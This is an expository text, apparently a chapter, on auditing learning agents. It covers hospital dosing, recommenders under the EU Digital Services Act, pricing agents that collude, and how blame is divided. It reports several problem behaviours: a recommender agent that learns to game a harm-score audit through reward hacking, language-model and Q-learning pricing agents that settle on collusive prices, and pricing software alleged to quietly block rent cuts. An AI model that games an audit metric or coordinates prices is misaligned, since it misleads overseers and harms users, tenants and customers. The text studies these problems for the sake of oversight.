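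An auditor can use the probability of each recommendation to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without trying that policy on patients. This is called off-policy evaluation. Suppose that, for one type of patient, clinicians consider a standard dose and a lower dose equally acceptable. The agent proposes the lower dose with probability 0.2 and the standard dose with probability 0.8. The hospital is considering a policy that would propose the lower dose with probability 0.6 and the standard dose with probability 0.4.

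The auditor weights each logged case by the ratio that YouTube's engineers used to correct their training data, the new policy's probability divided by the old one's. A lower-dose case has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so it counts three times. A standard-dose case has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If success means that blood pressure is in the safe range an hour later, 100 cases might look like this:

| Proposed dose | Cases | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
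|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| Standard | 80 | 48 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | – | 72 |

The old policy succeeded in 64% of cases, and the estimate for the new one is 72%.

The estimate depends heavily on a few patients. If the lower dose had worked for 12 patients instead of 16, the estimate would have been 60%. Weights also multiply over a sequence of decisions. If the agent proposed the lower dose for a patient ten hours in a row, that patient's weight would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and one case could determine the whole result. An agent that plans over long periods is therefore particularly hard to evaluate from its logs.

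An agent that always proposes the same dose in a given situation produces no evidence about the alternatives. To get that evidence, the hospital has to let the agent vary its proposals a little, which is defensible only where clinicians consider each option acceptable.

The hospital knows how likely the agent was to make each proposal, but not how likely the clinician was to give a particular dose, because her choice may depend on something the log omits, such as the patient's cold fingers. The auditor can still estimate what would happen if the same clinicians received the new policy's proposals, but that estimate could become unreliable if they started to trust the agent more or less than before.

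Few organisations can audit a changing system well. Rawat finds that almost every confirmed deployment of reinforcement learning comes from a handful of very large platforms and AI laboratories, which have the necessary logs, evaluation methods, engineers and volume of decisions. The improvements measured in these deployments range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent. With 100 cases, the hospital could not detect an improvement of that size, because its ordinary success rate of 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

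### Monitoring during health trials

A hospital that analyzes its logs only once a year may not discover a fault until months after it began. Two American health studies show how researchers can monitor a learning agent while it runs. Oralytics sends messages encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and HeartSteps suggests short walks. In each study, an agent decides more than once a day whether to send a message, and it uses participants' responses to update its policy during the trial.

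In 2024 Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues described how they monitored Oralytics to protect participants and keep the data usable for later analysis. Before the trial, they worked out what could go wrong and prepared fallback procedures for failures such as a missed policy update. During the trial, automatic checks alerted staff to problems. Both Oralytics and HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1, so their logs could be used for the kind of estimate described above.

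These precautions work best for faults that appear quickly, such as missing data or an implausible probability. A dosing agent would need them too, but its worst effects may be rare or slow to appear. If 2% of patients have poor circulation and the unit treats 100 patients a month, staff will see about two such patients before the next monthly retraining. If the hospital measures survival at 90 days, it will have replaced the policy about three times before the first results arrive.

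More alarms also mean more false alarms. If the hospital tracks 20 measures every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about one a week. Staff may start to dismiss alarms, much as tired users approve an AI assistant's requests.

### Simulated accounts and donated data

Outsiders rarely have a company's logs, but they can observe what it recommends, for example by creating simulated accounts. An auditor might open two accounts that behave identically, except that one lingers on videos about dieting, and compare their recommendations a week later. A difference is good evidence that the lingering caused it, especially if it recurs across many pairs. But simulated accounts follow a script, so they can't show how common an experience is among real users or whether it harms them.

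*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated users, played by language models, could steer a recommender to show them as many items as possible from a target group. After 20 rounds, they had reached 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the film-noir titles, about 3 out of 44. With 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the target items. An auditor whose simulated accounts never encounter a harmful video therefore can't conclude that nobody sees it.

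Zhou and colleagues ran these tests on research models, using public data about films and toys. A live platform would probably be harder to test. They note that system updates can make a learned strategy useless and that accounts that behave too single-mindedly may trigger the platform's filters.

Auditors can also ask real users to donate their data. For a 2022 study of YouTube, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected data from more than 22,000 volunteers. According to Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny*, YouTube's controls for rejecting recommendations were confusing and often suppressed unwanted videos only partly or temporarily. Donated data show what the site recommended to volunteers, but not what else it could have recommended, and volunteers may differ from other users.

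Either approach can put researchers at legal risk. Mozilla warns that platforms may take action against people who create test accounts or collect data automatically, and recommends legal protection for public-interest research.

### Tracing a recommendation through its components

Auditors sometimes need to know what caused a recommendation. In 2024 Vibhhu Sharma and colleagues proposed a framework that treats audits of recommenders as causal questions about how the recommendations would change if one thing were different. They used it to define measures of users' control over several rounds of recommendations. "Reachability" measures how far a user can change their own recommendations by behaving differently, and "stability" measures how far other people's behaviour can change that user's recommendations.

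Suppose a user has watched many dieting videos and wants to stop seeing them. High reachability means changing what she watches can lead the site to show her something else. It doesn't mean she knows which videos to choose, or that she should have to. Sharma and colleagues gave methods for auditors who can inspect the recommender's internal calculations and for those who can only observe its outputs.

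A large recommender combines many programs, and an auditor may need to know which of them were responsible for a recommendation. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a film recommender in which nine programs, called routes, each nominate up to 200 films. The system merges the nominations into a shortlist of 200, and a ranking model picks ten to display.

For one user, the ranking model put *Mary Poppins* 15th, so it did not appear. Li and colleagues switched off a route that had not nominated the film, and nothing changed. They then switched off three other routes instead, and the film still did not appear. When they switched off all four, it rose to sixth place. The first route had been keeping the film out by supporting its competitors, and the usual test of switching off one component at a time had missed this effect.

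Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for 258,809 user-item pairs. They identified at least one responsible component in 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the dataset and the method of merging nominations. Switching off components one at a time would have found at most 7.45% of the links between components and outcomes that the full analysis found.

The result also depends on the exact version of the system. When Li and colleagues changed how the system merged nominations, at most 2.39% of the outcomes changed. But for items that both versions left out, 21% to 54% of the routes implicated in the omission by either version were implicated by only one. An auditor who examines this month's version to explain last month's recommendation could therefore blame the wrong component, even if both versions make the same recommendation.

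FunnelAudit reruns every later stage after each change, which requires stored copies of the models. Nine routes that can each be on or off give 512 combinations to test. Li and colleagues don't claim that this is practical for a large commercial system, and they did not audit the ranking model itself. Their method starts from models that have already finished learning, so it can't show why a route came to favour certain films. They state that it doesn't establish intent or legal liability.

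### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their services create. These include risks to mental health, children, elections and fundamental rights. The assessment must cover their recommender systems. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

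Article 37 also requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation at the company's expense. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The company must later publish the audit report and the risk assessment, but it may remove confidential information.

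Regulators can also demand data and explanations of how a recommender works. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national authority can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers who meet certain conditions can request data already public on the platform.

These duties suit a changing system better than a single certificate would, but they leave gaps. A company must assess the risks again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Routine retraining doesn't clearly count as such a feature, even if it gradually changes what millions of people see. The British regulator Ofcom has proposed something closer to continuous testing. Burnat and Davidson (2026) report in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that an Ofcom consultation recommends collecting safety metrics whenever platforms test a recommender on real users.

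### The case against TikTok's feed

In the main enforcement case on recommenders, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It criticised the app's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender. The Commission said that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos could put them in "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to contest them.

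In November the Commission made a preliminary finding on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed these risks under Article 34 nor reduced them as Article 35 requires.

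Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission says TikTok failed to analyse them properly and introduce suitable safeguards. Listing a risk is therefore not enough to comply. TikTok was already subject to yearly audits, but it faced an accusation and a possible penalty for this failure only after the regulator investigated.

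Officials described the case to Martin and other journalists as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Isola argues that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds. The findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply.

TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The threat has had limited effect so far. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok and no far-reaching consequences.

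### Paying the auditor and opening the files

The DSA lets platforms choose and pay their auditors, who may fear losing a client if they are too critical. The law bans fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and bars it from selling the company related services in the year before and the year after the audit. A company can still choose a more lenient firm for its next audit.

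An experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that the concern is serious. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of the rechecks, and pollution is easier to measure than the effects of a video feed, but a regulator could still copy the whole arrangement.

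Mozilla proposes that a meaningful audit needs sufficiently independent auditors with access to the system, its data and its documentation, and a published report that others can scrutinise. For a learning agent, access should include earlier versions of the policy and the retraining data. A hospital that buys a dosing agent would have to secure this access in its contract with the developer, because an auditor who can only enter test cases can't find out why the agent's June version differs from its March version.

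In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The fine shows that regulators can enforce the access rules, though the Commission did not judge the effects of X's recommender.

### Passing an audit without reducing harm

An auditor with full access can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a regulator uses software to score each recommended item from 0 to 1 for apparent harm and requires the average score to stay below a limit. A platform may have several versions of the same harmful post, with different captions, thumbnails or wording. It can meet the limit by showing the versions with the lowest scores, even though users see just as much harmful material.

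Burnat and Davidson demonstrate this with a small invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an obvious version, scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and a disguised version, scored between 0.10 and 0.15. They assume the platform earns slightly more from the disguised versions. If the audit limits the average score to 0.20, the most profitable strategy is to show only one disguised harmful item. The platform's average score is 0.15, so it passes the audit even though everything it shows is harmful.

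This deception can arise without anyone planning it. If engineers subtract the audit score from a learning agent's reward, the agent can learn by trial and error that disguised versions earn more reward. This would be another case of reward hacking, and managers could take the falling audit score as a sign that the recommender has become safer.

The remedy that Burnat and Davidson propose is to group equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. A disguised post that would have scored 0.15 then scores 0.95, like the obvious one. The platform's best strategy under the same limit is to show a harmless item that scores 0.14 about 92.6% of the time and a harmful one the other 7.4%, since

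0.926 × 0.14 + 0.074 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

In the example, switching from the original scores to the group scores reduces harmful exposure from 100% to 7.4%. It also reduces the platform's earnings from 0.82 to 0.672 on the example's scale, so the platform has a reason to oppose the change. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the switch reduced average harmful exposure from 100% to 11.6%.

The group scores also support a guarantee that holds whatever the platform chooses to show:

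H ≤ M/a + e

H is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, and M is the average group score. The auditor finds a by taking the highest score in each harmful group and choosing the lowest of these. The last term, e, is the largest error that mistakes in the grouping and labelling could cause. In the example, a is 0.85 and e is zero, so a platform that meets the limit of 0.20 can have a harmful share of at most 0.20/0.85, or about 23.5%. Without the grouping, the lowest score for any harmful version is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 200%, which places no limit on the harmful share.

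The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The auditor must publish the groups and the scoring method before the platform responds, the platform must be unable to use new versions outside those groups, and the software must recognise at least one version of every harmful item. If the software's highest score for one harmful group is only 0.05, the calculated maximum rises to 400%.

The groups must also be accurate. If a group mixes harmful posts with harmless ones, its label will be wrong for some of them. An average annotator accuracy of 95% is not enough, because a platform could show only the mislabelled 5% of posts. The auditor needs a limit on the error for each individual version, which would be expensive to establish for a catalogue of millions of videos.

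All the tests use invented scores and earnings, even the one that takes its hate speech examples from a public benchmark. They show that a platform could game such a measure, but not that any platform does. The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of the limit, sampling errors or attempts by the platform to influence the rules. With a learning agent, the auditor would have to update the groups whenever new versions of harmful posts appeared, because the agent might learn to favour these versions before the next yearly audit.

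## Price-recommending agents that learn to coordinate

An auditor who examines only one agent can miss harm caused by how several agents respond to one another. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street, and each has an agent that recommends rents. Every month each agent proposes a rent about 1% higher than the last and close to what the neighbour charges, so each landlord's manager approves it. After a year, a $1,500 flat costs about $1,690. If competition would have kept the rent at $1,500, tenants are paying about $190 a month too much, even though neither manager saw a rent that looked unusual.

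Price-recommending agents can come to coordinate in two ways. Separate agents may each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, which is the case most of the experiments study. Competitors may also take advice from one vendor that pools their data, as in most of the court cases.

### How two agents learn not to undercut

Suppose each agent chooses a high or a low rent every month, receives as input what both landlords charged the month before, and is rewarded with its landlord's profit. If both charge the high rent, each landlord earns 10. If both charge the low rent, each earns 5. If only one charges the low rent, that landlord fills its flats and earns 13, while the other earns 2. In any single month, the low rent earns more whatever the other landlord charges, so two agents that maximized only the current month's profit would both charge it.

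Agents that count later months can settle on a different rule: charge the high rent if both landlords charged the same last month, and otherwise charge the low one. An agent that undercuts then earns 13 instead of 10. The next month both charge the low rent, so it earns 5 instead of 10, and the month after that both return to the high rent. With a discount factor of γ, undercutting pays only if

3 > 5γ

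or γ is below 0.6. At γ = 0.95, the agent would gain 3 now and lose 4.75 later.

The agents can learn this rule without anyone programming it. They exchange no messages, and each sees only the rents. At first both try rents more or less at random. An agent may find that after it undercuts, the other usually charges the low rent too, which reduces its estimate of what undercutting is worth. The agent that was undercut learns that it earns more by matching the low rent than by keeping its own rent high. As the agents experiment less, their policies can settle into a pattern that neither has a reason to change.

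### The Calvano experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether agents learn to coordinate prices. They had two Q-learning agents set prices for two firms in a simulated market. The firms had the same costs and sold similar products. Each agent chose among 15 prices, remembered only the two prices from the last round, and had a discount factor of 0.95. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92.

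The researchers measured the result by the share of the possible extra profit that the agents captured:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the agents' average profit after learning, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price, and πᴹ is each firm's profit under a single owner. Δ was 85% in a typical setup, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for one round. The other agent cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to the high price. Economists expect this pattern from a cartel.

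### Objections to the experiment

The agents took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about 19 months at one price a minute. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a newer kind of reinforcement-learning agent could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. Slow learning is therefore a weaker objection for online shops than for landlords, who would still need well over a century at one price a day.

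A firm could train its agent in a simulator before deploying it, but the agent might not coordinate with a rival agent it hadn't trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a replication of the Calvano experiment, paired trained agents from separate runs after stopping their learning, and coordination fell by 80%.

The replication's results are also evidence against the explanation that prices stayed high because a price war would have made departing from them unprofitable. Cutting the price for a single round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had argued. But the best possible plan against each frozen rival raised profits by 17.5% on average. The agents kept prices high because they had never tried that plan.

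*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, sustained by rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, in which the agents have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Frick's results fall between the two. Learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations, and in the others an agent could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating. Customers pay the same high price in either case, but the remedy may differ. A competitor with a better agent could break up spurious collusion by finding the profitable price cut, but under genuine collusion it would have no reason to cut its price.

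An agent's design also strongly affects the prices it settles on. In 2022 the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that agents that learned only from the prices they had charged settled well above the competitive price, while agents that also worked out what other prices would have earned settled close to it. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most of the experiments use Q-learning, but there is no evidence that it is especially common in commercial pricing.

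Other learning methods can also produce high prices, sometimes without any punishment. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which two simple agents happened to test prices in step. If both raise their prices at once, neither loses many customers, so each may treat its own increase as harmless.

### Language models as pricing agents

In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave the pricing task to language models, mainly GPT-4. Each model received a description of its job, recent prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. In a market similar to Calvano's, pairs of models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude.

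The wording of the instructions affected prices. Models told to put long-run profit first charged more than models whose instructions also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units. A manager would see nothing wrong with either instruction. The models that charged more also wrote plans that put more emphasis on avoiding a price war.

These models' policies were fixed during the experiment and only the text they received changed, so they did no reinforcement learning. The objection about slow learning therefore doesn't apply to this result, because the models had already learned about price wars from their training text. But the result comes from a simulation with very few sellers and models that are now several generations old.

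### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it. They took sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker reactions to rivals, as a sign that it had adopted the software at that point.

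A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, and that change might also affect its profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, which depends less on local conditions.

Adopting the software raised profit margins, but only at stations with a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An early draft of the study reported that this increase was 28% and began about a year after the second station adopted. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without a competitor should have benefited too. The delay is also consistent with agents that needed time to learn.

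The study can't show how the software produced the higher margins. The researchers never saw the software, so they couldn't check whether it had learned to punish price cuts. They also didn't know whether competing stations had bought it from the same vendor. A shared vendor could have coordinated the stations' prices without either agent learning anything about price wars.

### RealPage and the landlords

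RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. Its models predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment and how likely a current tenant is to renew, and the software applies pricing rules to these predictions to calculate a rent. The software is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the case is the fullest record of what happens when many competitors take advice from one source and each keeps the right to refuse it.

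The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's two main products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this data and to use software designed to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

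Landlords could reject a recommended rent, but the government alleged that RealPage discouraged them from doing so. According to the amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), the software made accepting a rent easy and declining it slower and harder. RealPage's pricing advisers acted as a "check and balance" on property managers who might decline. A landlord that wanted to use its own advisers had to send them on a multi-day certification course, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

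RealPage also urged landlords to switch on "auto-accept", which put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving them. For those rents, managers only set the limits within which the software could act. The Justice Department alleged that Greystar, one of the six landlords, shared even its daily and weekly limits with its competitor Willow Bridge, as part of its standard auto-accept settings.

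Some of the software's rules allegedly favoured rent increases. RealPage calculated a floor and a ceiling for each rent from competitors' data, and recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. With a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,600, the software would raise a calculated rent of $1,350 to $1,400 but might leave one of $1,650 unchanged. A manager who reviews only the final number can't tell that the software has blocked a reduction.

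### What the settlement requires

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement's main terms closely match the allegations.

| Alleged practice | Settlement term |
|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data fed into each recommendation | RealPage may use only public data and the landlord's own data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions |
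| Competitors' current data trained the models | Confidential training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Declining a rent was harder than accepting it | RealPage may not impede overrides or reward landlords for accepting |
| RealPage promoted auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance |
| Rents could exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor | Rents must be able to pass both limits by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
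| Landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not host such discussions |

A government-chosen monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The government can also inspect the code and ask how RealPage trains the software. The settlement lasts seven years but can end after four. RealPage pays no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025).

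The government has also settled with several landlords. The judge approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and the government filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July. In a separate case brought by renters, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies in that case deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on who was right.

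It is therefore still uncertain how much the software raised rents. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average cost of $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used pricing algorithms, but the figure depends on a model of what rents would have been under competition. Under the settlement, one vendor also still advises many competitors using models trained on their pooled, though older, data. The Justice Department says the models can't be tuned to a local market because they may not use geographic detail finer than a state, or finer than the whole country for new models.

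### Is there an agreement?

The main US law against price-fixing is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and the case for companies that use pricing agents rests on four steps:

1. Section 1 prohibits only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.
2. Charging the same price as a competitor is not an agreement, even if a company does it knowingly.
3. Companies whose separate agents react to each other's prices, or who independently buy the same software, have made no agreement with one another.
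4. Their high prices therefore don't violate Section 1.

American courts accept the first two steps. The third seems right when two separate agents learned to coordinate without their owners planning it. Learning to avoid a price war isn't an agreement with anyone, and an agent's owner may not know what it has learned. The harder cases involve a shared vendor, and two federal appeals courts have reached different results about the same company.

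Cendyn sells software that recommends hotel room prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Cendyn and several Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The court held that a hotel's contract to buy advice did not restrain competition. The hotels were free to set their own prices, and if they often accepted the recommended ones, that could simply mean they trusted the advice. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm with several competing clients.

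The ruling is narrow. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, and they had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The judges noted that sharing such data might change their analysis. They also left open whether a company restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outsider. They said that the freedom to refuse a price would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow the recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*).

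In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar lawsuit over casino hotels in Atlantic City. Here the guests did allege that the software combined the hotels' confidential data and that each hotel knew the others were contributing. They also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. That would be strange for competing casinos, which normally want cheap rooms to attract gamblers.

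In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the hotels argued that they could override any price. The Third Circuit answered that companies fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always stick to them. It gave weight to an alleged acceptance rate of 90% and to obstacles to refusing: only certain staff could override a price, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. The court added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

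Much of the difference between the Third Circuit's decision and the Ninth Circuit's comes from what the guests alleged, although Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision as a break from the Ninth. Both courts would treat an agreement to follow recommendations as illegal, and neither considers the right to refuse them a complete defence. They differ more in how readily they infer an agreement from the way people use the software. The Third Circuit decided only whether the case could proceed, so the guests still have to prove their claims.

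### The California and New York laws

In 2025 two states passed laws that depend less on proving a traditional agreement. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. It also bans using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, though this adds little to existing law. People who sue no longer have to present facts suggesting that the companies weren't acting independently.

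New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It covers software that collects rents or other lease data from two or more landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such a recommendation, the law treats the landlord as having entered an illegal agreement, even if they never communicated with a competitor.

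The importance of a manager's freedom to refuse therefore depends on which law applies. Under *Gibson*, it supports the argument that the software contract restrains nobody. Under California's ban on coercion, it may decide the case, and a court might have to determine whether a low score for overriding prices amounts to pressure. In New York, it is largely irrelevant, because a landlord who adopts a recommended rent has used the recommendation even if they could have refused it. Neither state's law clearly covers two landlords whose separate agents learned to coordinate by observing advertised rents.

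### What overseers could check instead

In the opening example, managers usually compared a rent with the neighbour's rent, which had risen too. Telling them to check each rent more carefully would therefore not have helped the tenants. Overseers need to look at something other than the individual price.

Data sharing is the easiest part to oversee, because an auditor can trace which data a vendor uses and test whether one landlord's confidential records affect another's recommendations. RealPage's monitor has the powers to do this. But a ban on pooling data doesn't stop agents from learning to coordinate through public prices, and hiding those prices would make it harder for tenants to compare flats.

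Overseers could also examine how an agent learns. Before a release, the developer could run copies of the agent against each other in a simulated market where the competitive price is known, then repeat the test with agents from separate training runs. Forcing a single price cut and watching the response is not enough, because the 2026 replication found profitable plans that this test had missed. A developer could also choose a learning method that estimates what other prices would have earned, or shorten the agent's planning horizon. In the two-landlord example, any discount factor below 0.6 makes undercutting worthwhile, but an agent with a discount factor that low would also be worse at legitimate planning, such as holding a flat empty for a month before the busy season.

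The remaining option is to monitor the market. Regulators can notice that margins rise only where every competitor uses an agent, even if they don't understand how the agents work. The data for the petrol study were available because German stations must report price changes to the competition authority as they happen. Few rental markets have anything similar, and even in Germany the researchers had to guess which stations had adopted the software. A public register of which companies use which pricing software, and since when, would make such studies much easier.

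Acting on the results would be harder. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* warns against treating every high price as collusion, since a single firm's software can overprice without coordination. Rents also rise when housing is scarce. A regulator that penalised high rents directly would have to calculate the competitive rent for each neighbourhood, which is close to setting rents itself. It could more easily use unusual margins to decide which agents to test and which vendors' data to inspect.

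## Dividing blame between an agent, its reviewer and other agents

Agents working for two different landlords can together keep rents high, although neither could do it alone. In a hospital, a wrong dose usually reaches the patient only because an agent proposed it and a clinician accepted it. Computer scientists have developed formulas for dividing the blame in such cases. Depending on the formula, the same clinician can receive all of the blame, half of it or none.

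### Inefficiency and marginal contribution

The basic framework comes from Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. It covers parties who share one goal and act over a series of steps, and it scores their policies rather than single actions. If J is the expected discounted reward, the inefficiency to be divided is

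Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ)

Here πᵇ is the combination of policies that the parties actually follow, and π* is the best combination available. Δ is therefore the best achievable return minus the actual return. A party's marginal contribution is the improvement it could achieve by switching to its own best policy while the others keep their current policies. The same calculation works for any group of parties that switch together.

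Suppose the agent proposes a wrong dose, the clinician approves it, and this causes a loss of 1. Either could have prevented the whole loss, the agent by proposing the right dose or the clinician by overriding the wrong one. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of 1, so their blame adds up to 2 even though the loss is only 1.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, avoids this double counting. Each party's share is the improvement it makes when the parties correct their policies one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whether the agent or the clinician goes first, that party prevents the loss and leaves the other nothing to improve, so each party's share is half the loss.

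### When nobody could have prevented the loss alone

Now suppose the hospital adds a pharmacist, and the patient gets whichever dose at least two of the three parties choose. All three choose the wrong dose, and the loss is again 1. No party could have prevented the loss alone, but any two could have.

Marginal contribution now gives everyone zero. The Shapley value gives each party one third, because the second party to correct its choice prevents the loss, and each party is second in a third of the possible orders. The Banzhaf index, originally a measure of voting power, averages over groups instead of orders. There are four combinations in which the other two parties do or don't correct their choices. The clinician's correction prevents the loss in the two combinations where exactly one of them does, so her score is one half. The three parties' scores add up to 1.5, more than the loss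 itself.

The results that assign zero blame are the most troubling for oversight, because a hospital that judged its staff by marginal contribution could reduce everyone's blame to zero by adding a checker who makes the same mistakes as the others.

Definitions of responsibility based on whether a person could have prevented the outcome have the same weakness. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each hold enough pollutant to do harm. If they decide at the same time whether to release it, neither can guarantee that no harm occurs, so neither is responsible under this definition, even if both release the pollutant. If the second factory instead decides after seeing that the first has released nothing, it can prevent the harm and is responsible if it doesn't. One existing remedy is to hold the group responsible, but that leaves open how to divide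 the responsibility within it.

### What a fair division should satisfy

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compare the formulas by their properties. Validity means that the total blame never exceeds the inefficiency, and efficiency means that the two are equal. Rationality means that the members of any group receive no more blame in total than the improvement they could have achieved by themselves.

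Performance monotonicity requires that a party not receive more blame for switching to a policy that works equally well or better, if the other parties' policies stay the same. Otherwise, a party could have an incentive to do worse in order to receive less blame.

Blackstone consistency requires that an investigator's uncertainty about how the parties behave never increases anyone's blame. It is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

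Two further properties come from standard game theory. Symmetry requires equal blame for parties who contribute equally, and invariance requires zero blame for a party whose policy makes no difference in any group.

Another method in the paper, "max-efficient rationality", assigns as much total blame as the rationality limits allow. In the three-party example, it assigns zero blame to everyone. In the two-party example, it sets the total at 1 but doesn't determine the split, so blaming only the clinician would be as acceptable as blaming only the agent. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, average participation.

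| Method | Two-party example | Three-party example | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each | No | No | No | Yes |
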